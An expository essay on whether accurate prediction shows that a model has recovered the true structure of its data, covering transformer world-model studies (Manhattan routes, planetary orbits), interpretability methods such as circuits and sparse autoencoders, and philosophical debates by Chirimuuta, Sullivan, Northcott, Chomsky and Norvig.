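Researchers can check a model that gives street directions against the actual map, but they have no known true process against which to check a brain classifier. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give directions between intersections in Manhattan. Each training example contained an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east", but no map.

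One network learned from shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Another learned from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn. On new journeys, the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks had learned a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the driver has the same destination, the same turns should be possible afterwards. If the routes lead to different places, some later series of turns should be possible from only one of them. The table gives scores for both tests, where 1 is perfect. It also shows how often the networks completed a valid route when 10% of their turns were replaced by the legal turn to which they gave the lowest probability.

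| Training routes | Same place | Different places | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The networks trained on shortest routes predicted well without recovering the street map, and they failed when a detour took them off those routes. The network trained on random walks did much better, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by its routes, they found streets running in impossible directions. Random errors do not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map gave a much more accurate reconstruction.

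Predicting legal next steps is a weak test because very different situations often allow the same steps. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. They prove that a model has recovered the rules if it identifies the legal next steps perfectly after every possible sequence, but a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee this.

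### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with a law of physics. In the 17th century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force between each planet and the sun:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Its squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would not move.

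In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues gave the network 100 small new tasks, each with an outcome that was a simple function of these quantities. A network that represented orbits in Newton's terms should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

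They also trained the network further on true values of the force, then described its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that matches a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas, none correct. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

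This comparison favoured the simple method because the network could not infer a planet's mass from its positions. The force depends on that mass, but the mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by including two true force values from each test system in the further training. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions again implied the wrong formula, so the disadvantage seems unlikely to explain the whole failure.

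Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn roughly as much about the structure as their original task requires. When they took a network trained to predict moves and then trained it to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

That partial knowledge was still useful. A transformer trained first to predict moves and then to identify which player had more pieces was 96% accurate on the second task, compared with 75% for one trained on that task from scratch.

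The taxi and orbit networks had fewer parameters than training tokens, so overparameterisation does not explain why they failed to recover the true structure. The experiments show that even very small prediction errors do not guarantee recovery.

### A reply on planetary orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. The paper reports that the network learned the order of the symbols only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

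They gave their own transformers ordinary numerical coordinates and added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the networks less sensitive to their own earlier errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. Under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one over short intervals. With a longer history, a network can fit an ellipse instead.

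Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which test how accurately a weighted sum of a network's internal values can reproduce a known quantity. The table gives the R² for each type of quantity.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given two positions represented the force almost perfectly, but the network given 100 positions predicted orbits better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Low variance has a similar advantage in regression.

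Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law describe the same orbits when a single planet circles a star, so the network did not learn a false model instead of a true one. Newton's law also covers other situations, such as several bodies pulling on one another, but the training task did not favour the more general description.

The experiment shows that a general-purpose network can represent the right physical quantity if its design suits the problem. It is weaker evidence that the network recovered Newton's law, because a linear probe shows that a quantity is available inside the network, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. A similar probe identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for the taxi network trained on shortest routes, even though that network's map was incoherent.

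The task was also easier than the one Vafa and colleagues set, because the star's gravity was the same in every simulation. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will perform better in unfamiliar conditions.

### Conditions that favour recovery

A method is more likely to recover the true structure when its assumptions match the process that generated the data. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network and recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. That network needed much more prior knowledge than the one with two past positions, but it led to an explicit formula.

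Sparsity, the assumption that most possible effects are zero, can help in the same way. Psychologists often use forms of the lasso to estimate networks of connections among symptoms or personality traits. Del Giudice reports that when the true network has only a few connections, these methods can recover them even from fairly small samples. However, the methods tend to find few connections whether or not the true network is sparse, especially when the sample is small, so a sparse result is poor evidence that the true network is sparse. Researchers therefore need an independent reason to believe an assumption such as sparsity before they conclude that the fitted structure is the true one.

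More varied data can also help. If an experimenter in the two-predictor example could set x₁ and x₂ independently, the predictors would no longer be correlated. About 40 test cases, instead of 650, would then be enough for the correct equation's expected advantage over a one-predictor model to reach twice its standard error. Such an experiment also tests whether the predictors affect the outcome or merely vary with it, which no measure of predictive importance can establish.

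The random walks gave the taxi network similar variety, because they included turns that a driver on the shortest route would never take. The random-walk data set was also much larger than the others, so variety may not account for all of the improvement. In Othello, too, a network trained on artificial games recovered more of the board's structure than one trained on championship games. In many fields, though, researchers cannot create such variety. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot change the volume of one region of a person's brain while holding the others constant.

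## What follows for interpreting large models

Researchers study large language models both to find out how they work and to learn about the world their training text describes. How far the statistical argument applies to this work depends partly on whether these models are overparameterised.

### Parameters and training tokens

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The table gives approximate figures that developers published for six open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.

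| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.16 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 770 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15 |

By this count, none of the six was overparameterised in pretraining. The count is rough because neighbouring tokens are correlated and web text is repetitive, so a trillion tokens carry less information than a trillion independent observations.

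Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, often reverses the ratio. If a developer adjusts all 8 billion parameters of a model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, there are 1,600 parameters per token. Many developers train only a small set of added parameters instead, but even these can outnumber the observations, as they did for Centaur.

The theory of interpolation therefore has little bearing on ordinary pretraining. The model is trained on most passages only once, and the text could often continue in several ways, so the model does not fit its training data exactly. There is no reason to expect a peak in its test error or to attribute its accuracy to harmless overfitting. Variance is also a smaller problem with trillions of tokens than with a few hundred observations, which weakens the usual argument for a small, false model. The theory is more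 relevant to fine-tuning and to pretraining on scarce text. In fine-tuning, many parameter values would fit the examples, and the pretrained values act like a prior.

Other parts of the argument apply whatever the ratio. Many facts appear only once even in trillions of tokens, so Feldman's reason for memorising rare cases still applies. Good prediction is also still weak evidence that a model has recovered the process behind its data, as the taxi and orbit networks showed.

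### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An interpreter may want to explain what a model computes, or to use the model to learn about the world. Del Giudice points out that interpretability methods typically show how a black box arrives at its predictions, not how the phenomenon being predicted works.

An accurate explanation of a model can still be wrong about the world. Every coefficient in the tuned ridge regression with a thousand small effects can be read directly, yet many have the wrong sign. Similarly, a perfect explanation of the orbit network would describe a wrong law of force. Anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model has to show that the explanation is accurate and, separately, that the model itself describes the world correctly.

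Showing that an explanation fits the model is already difficult, because several incompatible explanations may pass the same tests.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the algorithm that a network implements and the parts that carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria lead to a single answer, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

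One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

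- **Circuit first.** They removed parts of the network, ran what was left, and kept every sub-network, or circuit, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for all the ways of labelling a circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations.
- **Algorithm first.** They took a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those neurons' activations and checked that the output changed as the algorithm implied.

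The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search on this network covered only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though going beyond four made no clear further difference. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

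These totals exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the circuits probably differ by only a neuron or a connection. The test for circuits is also lenient, because a sub-network that can compute XOR by itself may not be what produces the answer in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an interpreter must also account for the parts of the network left out of the circuit. But the algorithm-first search used interventions on the full network and didn't identify a single algorithm either.

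### Circuits in language models

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the circuits that language models use to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met at the station, and Tom gave a ticket to", where the right answer is "Anna". It examines attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another.

He and colleagues tested a set of heads by replacing its activations with those from a different prompt. If the answer usually changed to the one the other prompt called for, the set carried the relevant information. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads for which the replacement changed the answer in this way more often than a chosen threshold.

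All six models in this test had the same architecture and were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models trained by another recipe needed two. These five differed only in their random seeds, but at a 95% threshold some needed two heads and others three. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a circuit found in one model exists in another that behaves the same way.

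The result is more encouraging for someone who studies a single model. In each of the five models, exactly one pair out of all 144 heads was sufficient at the original threshold. Looking for the smallest circuit can therefore determine where a language model carries some information, although Méloux and colleagues could not find a unique explanation that way in their toy networks. This search does not determine what algorithm the heads carry out. The smallest circuit can also depend on the threshold and the stage of training. At the 95% threshold, one model's circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two during the second half of its training.

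### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Many interpreters therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that each correspond, ideally, to one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder. Let h be the list of activations in one layer for one token. The autoencoder computes

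z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z measures how strongly each feature is present, σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero, and each column of W₂ is the activation pattern of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. Some versions also penalise the size of z, and others, known as TopK, keep only its k largest entries.

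There are usually many more features than entries in h, so many combinations of features could reproduce the same activations. The preference for sparse combinations selects among them, much as regularisation does in an overparameterised regression, but it does not always single out one combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

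Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the features depend on the random starting values. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximise the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if pairing by encoder weights (W₁) and pairing by decoder weights (W₂) gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both, where 1 means identical directions.

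Only 42% of about 33,000 features were shared between autoencoders for Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features still had convincing descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing description of a feature is therefore not evidence that a second autoencoder would find it.

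The instability depends on the method. Autoencoders with a penalty on z were more stable than TopK autoencoders. Training for longer increased the overlap, while using more features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic reading. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, with an average recurrence rate of about 75%. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, together they covered nearly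 the same region of activation space in every run, much as two people can use differently angled axes to describe positions on the same floor.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that sparse autoencoders, which are used to interpret models, can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the same features. They trained autoencoders on activations from different numbers of tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, one type of autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations only slightly worse than the reference did, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features will converge as the data grow if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. If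 several sets of features are equally good, more data will not determine which set the autoencoder learns.

### Surrogate models

Some interpreters fit a simpler surrogate model to a large model's outputs and use it to explain the large model, rather than examining the large model's internals. Del Giudice warns that surrogates face the same trade-off between prediction and explanation. Regularising a surrogate to predict the large model's outputs better will tend to make it less accurate as an explanation. The Rashomon effect may also recur among surrogates, with several doing equally well but giving conflicting accounts of the large model.

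Suppose a large model computes exactly 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the correlation between the inputs is 0.95, as in the earlier two-predictor example. A surrogate that uses only x₁ accounts for 97.5% of the variation in the model's outputs, even though the model gives both inputs equal weight.

The trade-off is easier to manage here than with data from the world. A researcher can usually query the large model as often as needed, and its outputs need not contain noise, so there is less variance to trade against bias. The researcher can also choose inputs in which x₁ and x₂ vary independently, which would expose the surrogate's mistake. But a surrogate that is too simple stays biased no matter how many queries it is fitted to.

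Even a very accurate surrogate can be wrong about a network's internal organisation. He and colleagues fitted surrogates to about 260,000 interventions on small networks, and the surrogates predicted the results almost perfectly. Yet about 1% of the surrogates were off by more than 20% on a measure of how far the network's parts work as a whole.

### The convergence hypothesis

Some researchers expect a good enough predictor to represent the world correctly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the internal representations of deep networks are becoming more alike as the networks improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, interpreting a very capable model would also be a way to learn about the world.

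One way to measure the similarity of two models is to compare which items each model represents most similarly. Suppose that 1,000 photographs have captions. For each photograph, a researcher lists the ten other photographs that a vision model represents most similarly to it. The researcher then lists the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to the photograph's own caption, and counts how many of them belong to photographs on the first list. Unrelated models would agree on about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

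*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can seem more alike merely because they are larger. On measures that compare whole arrangements of representations, chance similarity rises with the number of neurons per layer. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to have a pair that matches closely by chance.

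To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between the two sets of items many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The growth in overall similarity then largely disappeared. Vision and language models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the narrower hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

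Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the original hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, but its evidence, neighbour overlap, shows only a weak form. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in how they process their input, and they were more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, than on easier ones. Untrained networks were even more similar to one another than trained ones, so a high raw similarity score may mainly reflect a shared architecture.

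Architecture alone can't easily explain why a vision model and a language model represent the same things as similar, because images and text have nothing in common until training connects them to the same subjects. Some convergence therefore seems real. But it may reflect what people choose to photograph and how they describe it, and models trained on similar records can make the same mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows seen at night, correlations cannot show whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night".

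Convergence on neighbourhoods is compatible with the different circuits that He and colleagues found, because two models may represent the same two sentences as similar but use different attention heads to complete them.

### The disordered-internals hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that a network can produce the right output even when its internals are badly organised. They studied small networks that draw a picture by computing a colour for each pixel from its coordinates. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the images they liked. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

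The two kinds of network drew almost identical images. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as how far the mouth was open. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". They suspect that large models have the same fault and that it limits their ability to generalise and to keep learning.

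The experiment clearly shows that a network can produce a good output without orderly internals, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that only has to draw one picture gains nothing from representing how the picture might vary, whereas a language model trains on enormously varied text. He and colleagues found that two or three attention heads were enough to carry the answer in their sentence task, so at least some information in language models is not scattered.

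### Interpretable models instead of black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that black-box models are often unnecessary. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she discusses commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules using only age, sex and the number of previous offences was about as accurate as that software.

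Semenova and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy data lead analysts to choose simpler types of model, among which a larger share predict nearly as well as the best. An interpretable model is then more likely to be among the good ones. This fits the omitted-variable result, in which noise favours the smaller model.

Grote and Buchholz defend a related position on philosophical grounds in *Shaking up the dogma*. They say that accuracy and interpretability truly trade off only if nobody can have both and neither is clearly better. In their view, one of these conditions often fails once the purpose of the model is clear, because either a model exists that is both accurate and interpretable, or the purpose shows which quality matters more.

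Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, a qualification Del Giudice also makes. Open-ended text has no short list of meaningful variables to start from, and no one has built a model with a few readable rules that predicts text as well as a large language model does. Rudin's argument also concerns interpretability rather than recovery. A reader can see from the list of rules exactly how it produces each prediction, but not what causes people to reoffend.

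### What an interpreter can check

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, advises researchers to report how many features recur across random seeds as well as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations. Measuring recurrence takes a lot of compute because it requires training several autoencoders.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a screening method that takes less compute, using six statistics from one training run. Given one stable and one unstable feature from a small Pythia model, it ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. Ranking them by how often they were active was right only 61% of the time. The best single predictor was whether a feature had close neighbours in the same autoencoder. The method transferred well to larger Pythia models, but it worked on GPT-2 only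 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model.

A feature can be stable across runs without being real, since every run may share the same bias. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others in which autoencoders produced plausible features from networks with random parameters. An interpreter should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained network and discount any features that also appear there.

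Behaviour alone may reveal nothing about mechanism. Two networks built by He and colleagues, one with feedback loops and one without, gave identical outputs for every input at a given delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

They also proved how many interventions a claim needs. Let α be the acceptable probability of a false claim, and let D be the average information that each intervention provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. A method that is sure to confirm a true claim then needs, on average, at least

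log(1/α)/D

interventions. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300. Halving the gap between a circuit's success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number.

He and his colleagues applied this to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded each claim about a circuit and its expected cost beforehand, and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. The cost was within the predicted range for 89% of them. This is good evidence that interpreters can test claims about large models rigorously. However, the claim that at most three heads are sufficient means only that some such set exists, and doesn't establish what the heads compute or rule out other sufficient sets.

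Interventions can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about whether an artificial change can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. A successful intervention does not guarantee stability either. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, switching off the features linked to one category affected mainly that category. This worked about as well after 5 million tokens as after 500 million, although few of the features matched.

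Researchers often test a description of a feature by checking how well it predicts which new passages will activate that feature. For the Pythia features that Paulo and Belrose studied, the average score was 0.72 out of 1. But the new passages usually resemble the old ones, so a different kind of text would be a harder test, much as detours exposed the faulty map in the taxi network.

Further experiments on the model can only show what the model computes, so testing a claim about the world requires new observations of the world, such as Agrawal and colleagues' follow-up experiments on moral dilemmas.

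## Whether prediction without the true structure gives understanding

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a model that predicts well, but is wrong about how the world works, can help anyone understand the world. A version of the earlier two-predictor example is a useful test of their arguments. Suppose a farm's harvest depends equally on fertiliser and water:

harvest = 0.5 × fertiliser + 0.5 × water + noise

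Fertiliser, water and noise each have variance 1. Farms that use more fertiliser tend to use more water, with a correlation of 0.95. A forecaster who believes only fertiliser matters predicts that the harvest will equal the amount of fertiliser. On new farms, these forecasts are almost as accurate as those of the correct equation.

| Situation | Forecast change in harvest | True average change |
|---|---|---|
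| A farm happens to use 1 unit more fertiliser than another | +1 | +0.975 |
| The government gives a farm 1 unit of both | +1 | +1 |
| The government gives a farm 1 unit of fertiliser only | +1 | +0.5 |
| The government gives a farm 1 unit of water only | 0 | +0.5 |

The forecasts remain accurate as long as farms choose fertiliser and water as they did before. But a government that paid for fertiliser alone would get half the gain it expected, and it could not have foreseen this from the forecaster's record on ordinary farms.

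### Chirimuuta on models of the brain

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that in some areas of neuroscience, better predictions come with a loss of understanding. One of her examples is the decoder, a program that infers a person's intended movement from activity in the motor cortex, for example to steer a robotic arm.

For nearly three decades, researchers used a decoder called the population vector algorithm. It assumes each neuron fires most strongly for one direction of movement, and adds up these directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires. If the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron moderately, the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. The algorithm also assumes, wrongly, that the preferred directions are evenly distributed. Researchers later trained a recurrent neural network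 that makes neither assumption. It got users to their targets faster than a standard linear decoder, but its builders cannot describe how it relates firing to movement.

Research on vision has followed a similar course. Early models added up the light falling on different parts of a cell's receptive field, the area of the scene the cell responds to. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well, but not to natural scenes. A neural network trained on the responses of retinal cells to random flicker predicted their responses to natural scenes much better.

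Chirimuuta's argument runs as follows:

1. Neurons in these areas compute complicated, nonlinear functions, so a model must approximate those functions closely to predict well in natural conditions.
2. A model gives understanding only if scientists can tell roughly what it will predict without doing the calculation. (She takes this test from the philosopher Henk de Regt.)
3. Models complicated enough to predict well fail this test, or do worse on it than simple models.
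4. Therefore, in this field, more accurate models give less understanding.

She adds that the simple models give understanding even though they are false. She thinks this favours a "non-factive" account, in which understanding does not require a true model.

Chirimuuta expects the third premise to remain true. Even if someone could write out the function a trained network computes, it would have too many terms for a person to see how each one matters. She doesn't claim that the trade-off holds throughout science. Peterson and colleagues' work on risky choice suggests that an accurate network can sometimes help reduce the trade-off.

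Grote and Buchholz would also ask whether it is hard to choose between the network and the simple model. An engineer building a robotic arm has good reason to prefer the network, while a scientist forming hypotheses about neural circuits has good reason to start with the simple model.

The harvest forecaster's equation is a problem for the non-factive account. Anyone can tell what the equation implies about extra fertiliser without calculating, but the effect it implies is twice the true one. So a model can be easy to use without giving understanding of what it describes. Chirimuuta could reply that a false model need only be "true enough" for its purpose, in the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase. That seems right, but it means the model must be roughly true about whatever its user wants to know. The population vector algorithm may give understanding because it meets this condition. Many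 motor neurons do fire more for some directions than for others.

### Sullivan on opaque models

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that not knowing how a model works is a smaller obstacle than it seems. She distinguishes between understanding a model and using it to understand something else.

Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin, representing people of different races, are scattered on a board. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

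Sullivan's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing how a computer carries it out, or whether it runs on a computer at all.
2. Until researchers had evidence that such preferences influence where real people move, the model showed only how segregation could arise, not why it does.
3. Neural networks are similar, because their builders know the general design and training method but not the details of what the network has learned.
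4. Therefore, the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a neural network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted a range of diseases, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. She says its success explains how it is possible to predict these diseases from records, but not why a particular patient becomes ill, because the network may rely on proxies rather than causes.

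The comparison with Schelling's model has a weakness. Everyone who uses that model knows the rule that is supposed to explain segregation, so researchers knew what evidence to look for. The users of Deep Patient don't know which patterns in the records its predictions depend on, so they cannot easily check whether those patterns reflect causes. Sullivan accepts that a model would explain little if people knew only its inputs and outputs. She also points to methods that show which parts of an image a classifier relied on, such as the snow behind a wolf. These methods are used to reduce link uncertainty by reducing opacity, so the two problems are not independent.

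The harvest forecaster's equation is completely transparent and still wrong, which supports Sullivan's view that transparency isn't enough. A trial that gave extra fertiliser to randomly chosen farms would reveal the mistake. Transparency would still help, because the experimenters could see from the equation which input to vary.

Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan misidentifies what is missing and overstates how much machine-learning models explain. Jensen regards them as phenomenological models, which describe a relationship in the data but not the mechanism behind it. On this view, the real obstacle to understanding is "mechanism uncertainty". This fits the harvest case well, because the data show clearly that fertiliser helps to predict harvests but not why it does.

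Sullivan has since qualified her position. She argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when a mistake would do more harm, researchers need stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency about how it works.

### Northcott on elections and the weather

Northcott (2017), in *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, opposes the common advice that sciences which predict badly should aim for explanation instead. His argument has three premises:

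1. A causal explanation must correctly identify at least some of the causes.
2. Scientists are justified in claiming to have identified a cause only if the claim has had empirical success, for example in a forecast, an experiment or an analysis of past events.
3. In many fields outside the laboratory, models drawn from theory have had no such success, while models built purely for prediction have.
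4. Therefore, scientists in those fields who put theory first get neither prediction nor explanation, and should put prediction first.

In the 2012 US presidential election, several forecasters correctly predicted the winner in every state by combining opinion polls. Political scientists also have models based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth, which are supposed to explain results as well as predict them. The best of these miss the governing party's share of the vote by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, or about 5 points in the gap between the candidates. Models that use different economic variables achieve similar accuracy, so Northcott sees little reason to believe that any of them identifies the causes.

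His other example is weather forecasting, where seven-day forecasts had become as reliable as three-day forecasts were 20 years earlier. Forecasters often achieved this by choosing whatever worked. When a more realistic setting for the height of mountains caused errors in winter winds, they doubled the height. They also left the interaction between ocean and atmosphere out of one model because including it made the results slightly worse.

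The weather example shows that trial and error can work better than theory in deciding how to represent the details. It doesn't show that forecasters can do without the true structure, because their models still centre on the equations of fluid motion, which Northcott accepts are approximately true.

The harvest forecaster is a difficulty for Northcott's further claim that when a causal model predicts accurately, as Newton's does for a falling cannonball, its accuracy justifies its causal claims. The forecaster's causal model predicts accurately, but its causal claim is false. Northcott's first premise excludes it as an explanation, but someone who saw only the forecasts could not know that. Predictive success is better evidence about causes when the tests include cases in which the possible causes vary separately.

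Northcott also points out that purely predictive models often support successful interventions. For example, doctors know that some chemotherapy drugs work without knowing how. In such cases, researchers have tested the intervention itself. A fertiliser trial would likewise let the government predict the effect of more fertiliser on similar farms, even if nobody knew how fertiliser makes plants grow. Wrong beliefs about mechanism are therefore most dangerous when someone uses a model to predict the effects of an untested intervention.

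### Chomsky and Norvig on language

At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who use statistical models of language. He said that they had a notion of success that was new in the history of science, which he described as "approximating unanalyzed data". The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. As Norvig reconstructs it, the core of Chomsky's complaint is this:

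1. Science looks for the principles behind the facts, and an accurate description of the facts is not enough.
2. Statistical models imitate language by the wrong process. A speaker starts with a meaning, gives it a grammatical structure and then turns that into words, without consulting any probabilities.
3. Therefore, the success of these models is irrelevant to the science of language.

In reply to the first premise, Norvig says that science has always needed both facts and theories. He regards engineering success as evidence, but not proof, that a model is scientifically right. To show that scientists value accurate description, he looked at recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and at the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged that all the work was more about accurate modelling than insight. This is weak evidence because he was the only judge, and he admits that he may be biased.

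Norvig has a stronger reply to the second premise. Chomsky's best-known objections concern Markov chains, which predict each word from a fixed number of previous words. A Markov chain cannot connect "she" with "fiddles" if enough repetitions of "ever" come between them, but other statistical models can. He also argues that listeners have to use probabilities, because they must guess what a speaker meant from noisy sounds.

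Chomsky also objected that a child could not learn a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. Norvig replies that a child would not have to learn them one at a time, because regularisation can set many of them close to zero together. This answers the objection about numbers, but it doesn't show that children learn this way.

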